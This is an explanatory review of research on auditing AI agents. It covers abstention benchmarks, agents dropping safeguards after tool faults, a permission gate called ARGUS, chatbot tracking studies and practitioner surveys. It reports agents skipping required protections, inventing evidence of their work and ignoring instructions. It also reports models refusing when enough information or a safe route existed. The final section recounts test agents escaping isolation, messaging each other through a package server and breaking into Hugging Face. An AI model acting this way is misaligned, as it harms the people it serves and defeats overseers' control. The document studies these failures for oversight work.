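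In one of two case studies, Codex added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. Codex then looked at how similar functions handled missing data, added a safeguard and ran a second test. In its final message, it reported one passing test run, but the graph showed which test covered the original function and which covered the safeguard. For the email agent, such a graph could link "I have replied to the client" to the mail server's confirmation, and would ideally show that nothing supports the discount.

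Since a model draws the links, they can be missing or wrong, and Kim and colleagues warn that they may change if someone rebuilds the graph. LEDGER therefore keeps a record of how it built the graph, which helps a reviewer tell the agent's errors from the tool's. Kim and colleagues did not measure how accurate the links are or whether reviewers find more errors with them. A *supports* link also does not establish a cause, a distinction Wang and colleagues make in their provenance graph. To learn whether the result led the agent to make the claim, the reviewer would still have to run a counterfactual test.

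### When the logs are missing

Suppose three agents had worked on the email to Keller, one looking up records, one drafting and one editing, and the company had lost its logs and had only the finished text. Nian and colleagues report on their own method, implicit execution tracing, which tries to recover from the text which agent wrote which part.

The method has to be in place before the agents write anything. It slightly changes the probabilities with which each agent chooses its next token, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. In a simplified version, each agent's key marks half of all tokens, and the software raises the chance of choosing a marked token from 50 to 60 per cent. A passage of 200 tokens would then contain about 120 marked ones. Text written without this change would contain at least that many less than 1 per cent of the time. A passage of 20 tokens would contain about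 12 marked ones, but at least that many would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so short contributions are hard to attribute.

An auditor with the keys slides a window along the text and looks for points where the pattern changes. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' contributions, with a similarity score of 0.912 to 0.949 out of 1.

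In a harder test, the researchers removed all agent identifiers, and attribution scores fell to between 21.51 and 24.45 per cent. Rival methods scored at most 4.17 per cent. The harder test scores whole agents rather than tokens, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Random guessing among four to six equally likely agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time. The result is therefore too weak to use for assigning blame, unless the test is stricter than a simple choice among the agents. The rival methods' very low scores suggest it may be.

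Even a perfect attribution would identify only the author of a passage. It would not recover the tool calls, the documents the agents read, or the messages between them that never reached the final text. It also would not show whether the email broke a rule or someone altered a record. If the editing agent rewrote the drafting agent's sentence about the discount, the sentence would be attributed to the editing agent, although the mistake came from the draft.

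## Experiments on missing information, failed tools and recovery

An agent that cannot find a delivery date should leave a draft and report that the date is missing. Researchers test the simplest version of this situation with single questions that lack a needed fact. In harder versions, an agent's records conflict or its tools fail partway through a task.

### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. A reliable model would ask for the weight. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a fact, and others rest on a false premise, have no known answer or concern events after the model's training. The researchers created some of the questions by deleting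 everything before the final sentence of mathematics and science problems, so that a problem might read only "How much change does she get?"

The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Asking for a missing fact or pointing out a false premise counts as abstaining. A small language model classified the replies, and its classifications matched the human labels on 88 per cent of a labelled sample.

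The 20 models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Their scores ranged from almost perfect on questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models were barely better, even when Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and they abstained less even in mathematics, their main subject. With more room to reason, one of them got more answerable questions right but abstained no more often on unanswerable ones, and sometimes less.

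The chain of thought often contained doubts that the final answer omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but still fail to abstain. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores separately whether a model notices the missing condition and whether it abstains. An agent harness that reads only the final answer will miss doubts that appear only in the chain of thought.

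### Documents that do not contain the answer

Agents usually answer from documents that the harness has fetched. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The best automatic judge of sufficiency, Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched human labels on 93 per cent of 115 difficult cases.

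Adding documents made the models more willing to answer.

| Model | Questions on which it abstained, without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this drop is welcome, because the documents often supplied the answer. When they did not, the models frequently gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. They were still right in 35 to 62 per cent of such cases, sometimes from knowledge acquired in training and sometimes by luck on a yes-or-no question. A harness that blocked every answer given with insufficient context would therefore lose many correct ones. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10 per cent.

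This check cannot detect forgery. A sufficient context can contain a false answer, so a forged notice of Keller's new address would pass.

### Whether newer models abstain better

Results from 2026 show large differences between models but no steady improvement. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the right answer included and once with a wrong answer in its place. When the right answer was included, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2 per cent of questions, the Claude models on 36.1 to 48.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra on 63.0 per cent. Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

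A model's general tendency to abstain thus mattered far more than whether the answer was present. The test is hard, because a model that cannot produce the answer cannot easily detect that it is missing. Even so, a buyer who chose the model that abstains most often would not necessarily get one that detects when an answer is missing.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) measures how often models abstain on questions whose answers appear only in web pages published after a cut-off date.

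| Model | No search | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 6.7% | 73.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |

Here documents made the models abstain more, which seems to contradict Joren and colleagues, but their percentages cover all questions, including those the documents answered, while the percentages here cover only questions on which abstaining is right. The last column is the most relevant to agents, because they often search several times and each further search may bring in more text that looks like an answer. The benchmark's labels are imperfect, since a model whose training ended before any of the later pages appeared still scored 19.8 per cent for accuracy on the supposedly unanswerable questions.

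Developers can train models to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model that became better at abstaining after such training, including on two benchmarks absent from its training, although stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at it. But models can also abstain too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction between documents, while many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest. However, Claude also declined to answer in 25.9 per cent of cases that had enough information, compared with 6.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

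### Why tests reward guessing

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer instead costs λ points, the earlier rule for acting or stopping applies, with a stop costing nothing, and a guess is worthwhile only when

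p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with λ = 2 it is about 0.67.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) applies such penalties to published results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models are from 2024, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
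| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o answered more than seven times as many questions correctly as Claude 3 Haiku but scored lower under both penalties, and a program that never answers scores higher than all three models.

The same incentive can arise in training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared one family of models across successive stages of training and found that the models abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. They suspect that this reward teaches models to give a definite answer whatever the question.

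Some newer tests penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, introduced a knowledge test on which all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. Scores on the test's index run from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as correct ones. The best score was 33 on one leaderboard and 44 on a later one, where GPT-6 Astra ranked first.

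The second leaderboard gives Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 43, with 67 per cent of its answers correct. If the index is the correct share minus the wrong share, the model answered about 24 per cent of questions wrongly and abstained on only 9 per cent. It would then have given a wrong answer to roughly three quarters of the questions it did not get right, so its high score comes mainly from correct answers rather than from abstaining. The lowest rate of invented answers, 1 per cent, came from a model with about a billion parameters. A low error rate therefore means little without the share of questions the model got right.

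### Records that are stale, partial or contradictory

A question-and-answer test ends with a reply, so it can't show whether an agent would go on to change something based on a doubtful record. Jia and colleagues, whose simulated permit case appeared earlier, built 1,072 scenarios, 67 for each of 16 kinds of failure. One kind is misleading context, such as an outdated status or a summary that omits a failed inspection. The agent has tools for checking the source records, while another model, GPT-5.4, plays a user who urges the agent to proceed, usually for at most four turns. An episode counts as unsafe if the agent crosses a stated boundary, for example by closing a permit before a supervisor confirms it.

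Across 12 models, 77.9 per cent of the episodes with misleading context were unsafe, compared with 47.1 per cent across all kinds of failure. Based on a second judge's ratings, which gave nearly the same average, nine models failed in at least 99 per cent of the misleading-context episodes and GLM-5.1 in 36.6 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in less than 1 per cent. Some models could therefore handle these scenarios, and a company choosing a model would learn more from the individual rates than from the average.

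Jia and colleagues ran each scenario twice, once telling the agent that it was trusted to work independently and once warning it that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most models, but it did little to reduce the group of failures that includes misleading context. This makes sense, because a general warning does not tell the agent which record is wrong.

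Safer models did not generally get less done. In a subset of 2,688 episodes, GLM-5.1 was unsafe in 16.1 per cent of episodes and completed at least part of the task in 62.5 per cent, while Llama 3.3 70B was unsafe in 92.9 per cent and completed at least part of the task in only 16.5 per cent. The two Claude models were the safest, but they more often stopped when a safe way forward existed. Sonnet did so in 17.0 per cent of episodes and Haiku in 25.9 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for GLM-5.1.

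These rates depend heavily on GPT-5.4, which expanded the scenarios, played the user and acted as the main judge. Human annotators agreed with its verdicts 78.1 per cent of the time and with each other 80.0 per cent of the time, which suggests that many cases were borderline.

### Instructions lost in a summary

When Jia and colleagues reran 180 scenarios with a limit of ten turns instead of four, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3 to 49.4 per cent. The clearest increase was in scenarios about errors that build up over many steps, where unsafe episodes rose from 22 to 28 out of 35. The agents could still see the earlier conversation in these tests. In a longer run, the harness may replace that conversation with a summary that omits a standing instruction such as "never mention prices".

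If each summary has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping an instruction, the instruction has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten summaries. Shah and Kathrotia inserted lost constraints as faults in their scripted test, so it measured whether records reveal such a loss, not how often summaries cause one.

A company can measure the loss on its own harness by continuing a run from three versions of the context: the full history, the summary, and the summary with the instruction added back. Suppose the agent obeys the instruction in 98 of 100 runs with the full history, 70 with the summary, and 97 with the instruction restored. Then the summary's main defect is the missing instruction. If the figure stays at 70 with the instruction restored, the summary has probably lost something else the agent needed, such as the fact that a certain number was a price.

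The simplest precaution is to keep standing instructions in a part of the context that the harness never summarises. The model may still violate them, particularly when a tool fails and following them would leave the task unfinished.

### When a protective tool fails

Ma and colleagues built 12 tasks of three types to measure what agents do when an attacker makes protective services fail. An agent had to back up a file before changing it, scan a file and verify authorisation before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. Seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba attempted every task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 756 runs. The researchers judged the outcome from the files, uploads and queries rather than from what the agents reported.

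| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection missing, for any reason | Protection dropped after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | Not applicable |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Faults aimed at the protective tool | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

Targeted faults led agents to drop a protection far more often than random faults did, partly because agents encountered targeted faults more often. Agents still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs in which they dropped a protection after a fault. A company that monitored only task completion would count those 39 runs as successes.

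The first row is just as worrying, because a third of the runs lacked a required protection even though every tool worked. The agents had skipped the step on their own. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults it had worked without protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its own. For Qwen Plus, targeted faults raised the share of unprotected runs by 58.3 percentage points.

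A second experiment, with four of the models and 1,296 runs, varied how the tool failed and what it reported. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped protections more often as the number of possible failures rose, in 7 of 36 runs when the tool could fail once, 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern, dropping them in 13, 10 and 11 runs.

One might expect an agent to be more careful after a clear error than after a vague one. The wording made little difference.

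| Status the tool reported | Runs in which the agent then dropped the protection |
|---|---|
| Failed | 43 of 143 (30%) |
| Incomplete | 44 of 143 (31%) |
| Unknown | 48 of 142 (34%) |

All three statuses give at least some sign of a problem. The injected faults did not include a scanner that reports success without scanning anything, which would give no sign. That case resembles the empty search result discussed earlier.

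Some agents also received signed evidence of whether the protection was in place, along with a tool to verify the signature. For DeepSeek Flash with the "unknown" status, dropped protections fell from 6 in 36 runs to none. For GPT-4o mini, the evidence made almost no difference. In 68 runs, agents still planned unprotected operations after the verification tool returned authentic evidence that the protection was missing. Signed evidence that a scan never took place may therefore fail to prevent the upload unless software outside the model acts on it.

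### How ARGUS keeps the protection

In ARGUS, that software is a gate that refuses a sensitive operation until it meets the operator's conditions. Let O(P, a, s) be the conditions that the operator's rules P impose on action a in the current state s. ARGUS computes

outstanding conditions = those in O(P, a, s) without valid evidence

When a tool fails under ARGUS and the agent proposes another route, the new plan cannot remove a condition because the agent's plan does not appear in this formula.

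1. It tests the plan on copies, as described earlier. A trial scan does not count as a real one. For database tasks, it checks the query against an empty database with the same structure, so no client data is involved.
2. If every step meets its conditions, ARGUS issues an identifier that works once and is tied to the rules and the state at that moment.
3. When the agent submits the identifier, ARGUS compares the current state with the recorded one. If the state has changed, it rejects the plan, and the agent cannot reuse the identifier. Otherwise it tests the plan again.
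5. ARGUS checks the conditions once more immediately before each real operation. Tool calls outside any approved plan go through the same check.

Some of the evidence comes from the state of the system. For a file change, ARGUS looks for an identical copy of the original, so it would catch a backup tool that reported success without saving anything. It can't check a virus scan in a comparable way, so it has to rely on the scanner's result.

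### Blocking alone and blocking with help

Ma and colleagues tested four models in 864 runs. In half the runs the tools worked, and in the other half a protective tool failed the first three times the agent called it. A third of the runs had no defence, a third had the gate with a generic refusal message, and a third had the gate with a message that explained which condition was missing and how to meet it. All agents had the same recovery tools.

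All 97 runs with a missing protection were in the group without a defence. Neither version of the gate let one through in its 288 runs. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, a gate that checks every sensitive operation should produce this result, so it shows that the gate worked in this setting but not that a company's installation would cover every route.

Under tool failures, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek Flash completed more tasks when the gate gave guidance than when it gave a generic refusal. GPT-4o mini went from 9 of 35 tasks to 21 of 33, and DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly everything even with the generic refusal, and Qwen Plus gained only a little. On matching tasks, the gain for DeepSeek Flash was 22.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 36.1. For GPT-4o mini it was 30.6 points, but the interval extended to zero.

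The value of guidance depends on the loss from each unfinished task. On the raw figures for GPT-4o mini, guidance would rescue about 38 tasks in 100. If each stop counts as a loss of 1, as in the earlier email agent example, guidance avoids a loss of about 38 per 100 tasks. If each stop counts as 40, as for the agent that reorders medicine, it avoids about 1,500.

The plan tester seems to have contributed little to these gains. ARGUS accepted only 23 plans in the whole experiment, and the agents carried out 21 of them. A company could therefore start with the gate and informative refusals, and add plan testing later for tasks where the order of steps is hard to get right. It should send the guidance in those refusals only to the agent, since it can also help an outsider refine an attack.

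In a further test of 448 scripted cases, the original ARGUS design accepted all 112 operations that relied on outdated authority, because it rechecked files and evidence but not whether the operator had since withdrawn or changed the permission. With an added check of the current permission, ARGUS rejected all 112 and still allowed legitimate recovery. In a scripted payment, for example, ARGUS required a new approval when the fee changed from 20 to 21, even though the higher fee was within the permitted limit.

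### What simulated faults leave out

Injected faults are simpler and more predictable than real ones. In the 864-run test, the protective tool failed on its first three calls and then recovered, and an equivalent way to get the protection was always available. A real service may be slow for an hour, return half of its results or carry out a request after reporting a timeout. Ma and colleagues note that their guarantees do not cover transactions that span several systems. Jia and colleagues list unreliable tools among the things their simulation does not fully reproduce.

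The fault study tested seven models. Those from OpenAI were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, all from 2024 or 2025, and no Claude or Gemini model was included. The seven models' results differed widely, which is a good reason not to apply the rates to other models.

Fault injection also measures what agents do once a tool has failed, but not how often tools fail. Suppose a company's protective tools fail in one run in 1,000 and its agent drops the protection in 16.5 per cent of those runs. Tool failures would leave fewer than two runs in 10,000 unprotected. If the same agent skipped protections as often as the tested models did with working tools, it would leave about 3,350 runs in 10,000 unprotected. Checking protections in ordinary runs would therefore matter far more than preparing for outages, unless an attacker could cause an outage at will.

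## Observation of deployed systems and surveys of practitioners

Fault injection shows what an agent does when a scanner crashes. To learn how many companies run a scanner, review their agents' work or keep logs, researchers have used public code, bug reports, product documents, network traffic and interviews. These sources can show how common a practice is, but they can't establish what happened in a particular run, so even if 90 per cent of companies saved their agents' inputs, Keller's lawyer would not know whether this company did.

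### A security scan of six projects

Software can search an open-source agent's code for known weaknesses without running it. Nian and colleagues report using Agent Audit, a scanner built for agent code, to search six projects: OpenHands, SWE-agent, CodeAct, Gorilla, Generative Agents and MLAgentBench. The scanner produced 617 findings and rated 269 (44 per cent) as critical.

About 64 per cent of the findings concerned tool misuse, which here means that a tool accepts input from the model without checking it. Examples would be a mail tool that accepts any address or a database tool that runs any query the model writes.

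Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these results measure security, not auditability. They argue that security is a prerequisite, because a system that does not check its tools' inputs cannot produce trustworthy records. That is true of some weaknesses. If a tool lets the model run any command, an attacker could plant an instruction that makes the model alter the log. But a mail tool that accepts any address could still record every address in a signed log, while a tool with strict checks might record nothing. The scan would flag only the mail tool, even though it is the only one of the two that leaves evidence.

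The scan is also a weaker "lower bound" on the problem than Nian and colleagues suggest. A scanner that only reads code may flag an input that another part of the program checks, and only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier. Several of the projects are research software rather than commercial products, such as Generative Agents, which simulates a small town of characters, and MLAgentBench, which is a benchmark. A scan for auditability would look for different things, such as whether the code writes a log entry wherever it sends an email and whether that entry includes the email's text.

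### Failures that users report

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, studied failures of coding agents in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues (public reports filed by users) from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure and selected 789, of which human reviewers confirmed 547.

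Three annotators then labelled each report with the kind of failure, its severity and its contributing factors. A report could have several factors, so the shares below add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Contributing factor | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not give an instruction enough priority | 244 | 44.6% |
| It handled secrets or security settings like ordinary files | 141 | 25.8% |
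| It invented facts about the system | 136 | 24.9% |
| It set up a tool or service wrongly | 134 | 24.5% |
| It took a shortcut that only appeared to solve the problem | 122 | 22.3% |
| It failed to retrieve relevant context | 105 | 19.2% |
| It treated harmless work as a safety violation | 15 | 2.7% |

In one report of an ignored instruction, the agent changed a configuration file after the user had told it to add new code without modifying existing code. In a report of failed retrieval, the agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file instead of checking the current code, and proposed deleting a working feature.

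The annotators had to infer these factors because users rarely attach a trace. Some reports quote the agent's apology, such as an admission that it had been "taking shortcuts", but this generated text is weak evidence of a cause. A trace could also move a case from one row to another. If the harness had dropped an instruction from a summary, the user would see an agent that disobeyed, although the model never received the instruction. Al Hasan and Biswas tried to separate model failures from failures in the surrounding software in 15 reports, and attributed nine to the model and six to the software. They treat that split as preliminary.

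Collections of complaints also over-represent failures that users notice. Suppose agents ignore an instruction in 1,000 runs and miss a relevant document in another 1,000. Users know what they asked for, so perhaps 5 per cent of the ignored instructions lead to a complaint. They may never learn about a missed document, so perhaps only 1 per cent of those cases do. The collection would contain 50 reports of ignored instructions and 10 of missed documents, though both failures were equally common.

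Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers over-represent visible and severe failures, and that popular tools such as Claude Code attract more reports. They also warn that the data cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs succeeded. Yet they conclude that agents "rarely fail safely". The reports do not support this conclusion, because someone whose agent stopped, explained the problem and left the files intact would have had little reason to file one.

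The reports are better evidence that a kind of failure exists than of how common it is. In 53 of them, the agent had invented evidence of its work, such as test output or a history of changes. Even if such cases are rare, they are a good reason to have the harness, not the agent, write the audit record.

### What developers disclose

Developers' documents cover products that nobody has complained about. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which companies build agents for their own work.

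| What the public information describes | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No way to stop it, although it can run on its own | 4 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |

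Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behaved, so these counts reflect only what developers disclose. A product may keep logs that its developer never publicly mentions. For many of the company platforms, it was unclear from the documents whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

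A documented feature may also be switched off. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but a customer can set up an agent that starts automatically and acts without approval. A trace on the user's screen is not necessarily an audit record either.

According to the documents on stopping, some company platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A customer that suspects its email agent might therefore also have to halt the agent that handles orders. Under the earlier threshold rule, an agent needs less confidence to continue when stopping it is more disruptive, so these customers have reason to tolerate more doubtful behaviour.

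Outsiders often cannot tell that an agent contacted them. Only seven of the 30 agents had published stable identifiers that let a website recognise their traffic, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its web requests. If the email agent signed its requests too, the carrier would have evidence of the tracking query, and the company could not alter that evidence.

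### Measuring network traffic

Traffic measurements do not depend on what a developer discloses. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined 42 chatbot websites in May 2026. They opened accounts and submitted fixed prompts, such as a request for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. They then searched the outgoing traffic for the prompts, the conversation titles and the account's email address.

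Twenty-one of the websites leaked conversation titles to outside companies that track users, and nine leaked full prompts. Eleven of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts also gave trackers the user's email address, which lets a tracker link a question to a person.

Such a leak can happen without anyone intending it. Many chatbots generate a title that summarises the user's question and put it in the web page, where advertising and analytics scripts routinely read it. Scripts that would collect a headline on a news site therefore collect a summary of what someone asked the chatbot.

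In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) sent 20 chatbots the prompt "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company, and 15 shared the conversation's web address or identifier. Three sent readable text from both the prompt and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors saw. Private chat modes substantially reduced the tracking.

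An auditor cannot tell from traffic alone whether a company broke its privacy policy, and has to compare each flow with what the company said it would do. Bekos and colleagues, for example, accepted every cookie and consent request, so the policies may have covered some of the sharing the researchers found.

Jazlan and colleagues cite earlier research that made this comparison for GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT, and Actions, the outside services that GPTs can call. Only 5.8 per cent of Actions disclosed their data collection in their privacy policies. For over 37 per cent of GPTs, the researchers could not consistently match the disclosures to the data sent. An Action works much like a tool in an agent's harness, so these results are more relevant to agents than the findings on chatbot website tracking. They show that users could not have learned about the undisclosed flows from the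 policies, but not that those flows were harmful.

*AudAgent* (2025) describes a tool that automates such comparisons for agents. It focuses on data passing from the user to the agent and from the agent to third parties. Users struggle to follow either flow because a run can involve many unstructured messages and tool calls.

*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) examined ten AI assistants that users add to their browsers. Nine generated their answers on remote servers, and several sent whole pages there. One, Merlin, also collected what users typed into forms, including a social security number on a US tax website. These products may have changed since early 2025, but the same risk applies to any agent that sends page contents to a server.

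All three traffic studies recorded data as it left the user's browser, so they could not show where it went after reaching the provider's server. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT's website send data to ChatGPT's own address with fields associated with the analytics companies Datadog and Statsig. They could not tell from this traffic whether anyone passed the data on. If the email agent ran on a server, someone watching the employee's browser would see her request and the agent's closing message, but not the query to the carrier.

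The searches could also have missed a paraphrase, because Jazlan and colleagues looked only for their prompt, its keywords and details of the test account, including encoded and hashed versions.

### What teams say about their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a 47-question survey of people who build agents. The survey covered how people build, use and evaluate agents and what problems they have. Of the 306 respondents, 86 worked on systems in production or in a pilot, and the main results come from those 86.

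In 68 per cent of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74 per cent rely mainly on people to evaluate the agent. About 93 per cent serve people rather than other software. Interviewed teams said they release agents to their own employees first, because mistakes are less serious there and more people are available to check the work. They manage the risk of failure mainly by restricting the agent and leaving the final check to a person.

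A ten-step run is about as long as the email run, so a person could read the whole trace, but the survey figure does not show that anyone does. Human evaluation can also mean experts judging a sample of finished work, which would not stop a particular email from going out.

Some of the interviewed teams keep an old model in use because a newer one breaks their prompts. This would help an investigator who later wanted to rerun a saved context. But 17 of the 20 teams used closed models, and the providers of those models generally decide how long old versions remain available.

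Pan and colleagues found participants through professional contacts, conferences and an online course, so the survey probably over-represents teams with a strong interest in agents. Even a random sample of 86 would give the 68 per cent figure a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The survey also closed in October 2025, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating its figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

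Interviews can reveal work that would not appear in an agent's log. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned tasks with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. A record that starts with the first tool call would miss the limits and perhaps the agreed plan, so an auditor might not know what the developer had authorised. Seventeen interviews show that these practices exist, but not how common they are. Both researchers work at Microsoft, which sells such agents.

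People can also put effort into a review without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents on coding tasks. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably.

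These participants examined the work, unlike people with confirmation fatigue. In the email case, a conscientious employee might check Keller's address, the delivery date and the spelling but never open the contract that shows Keller has no discount. An approval record would show only that she approved the text. If the harness also recorded which documents she opened, an investigator could tell whether she had seen anything that could reveal the mistake.

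### Logs that no longer exist

Investigators can use only the records that still exist when they request them. In July 2026, Brandy Wityak, an incident responder at the security company LevelBlue, described her experience in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*. Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval.

Wityak said that organisations had often taken three days to answer a request for logs, then reported that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. Some had wrongly believed that they were recording certain events. In other cases, the system had deleted old log entries to make room for new ones.

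According to Wityak, firewall logs of connections to AI services are usually the first records to disappear, often before her team arrives. She considers them among the clearest evidence of what data left an organisation and when. They are better evidence of the timing than of the content, because a firewall commonly records the destination, time and amount of data but cannot read an encrypted message. To learn the message's contents, an investigator would need another record, such as the harness's copy of the tool call.

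Her employer sells incident response, and she gives no counts or retention periods. Organisations that need outside help may also keep worse logs than others. The interview therefore shows that missing logs are a real problem in investigations, but not what share of companies have this problem. The AI Act's minimum retention period would not solve the problem for most agents, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

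Different retention periods can also leave an investigator with only part of the evidence. Suppose the company keeps its agent's traces for 90 days and its firewall logs for 30. If Keller complains on day 45, the trace may list one query to the carrier, but the firewall logs that could show whether there were others will be gone. The company could find such gaps before a complaint by choosing a run from two months ago and asking staff to produce every record of it.

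## Case reports and what their records could show

Agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The two companies, an outside monitoring team and a group of invited investigators each examined part of the evidence. Few agent incidents have left so many records held by different parties, so this one is useful for comparing what each kind of record can establish.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw. It had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and one another, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, a server on OpenAI's network. They found they could leave messages for each other there, and later used flaws in the server to reach the internet. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran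 on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Record | Who held it | What it helped settle | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Hugging Face | Which systems and data the intruder reached | Whose agents they were |
| Agents' logs on a hijacked outside machine | Hugging Face, which recovered them | The order of about 17,600 actions | Why the agents acted |
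| Messages between agents | OpenAI | How the agents divided the work | Messages sent by other routes or on an earlier board |
| Transcripts with chains of thought | OpenAI | What each agent did and the reasons it wrote | Missing passages, exact times |
| Copies of files the agents left in public | A threat-intelligence team | Which tools and stolen files passed through two public stores | Most of the campaign |

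### Warnings that staff saw

*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, describes two months of activity "without anyone realizing what the agents were doing". But OpenAI's August technical report shows that staff had noticed parts of this activity several times.

| Date | What staff learned | What happened next |
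|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using Artifactory in this way |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were scanning the internal network and using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
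| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and, a day later, linked it to Hugging Face |

On 27 June, two weeks before the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, the responders had an accurate explanation of what they were seeing. Better logs would not have changed the advice to let the test continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. The company had no rule about who had to stop a test when this kind of evidence appeared.

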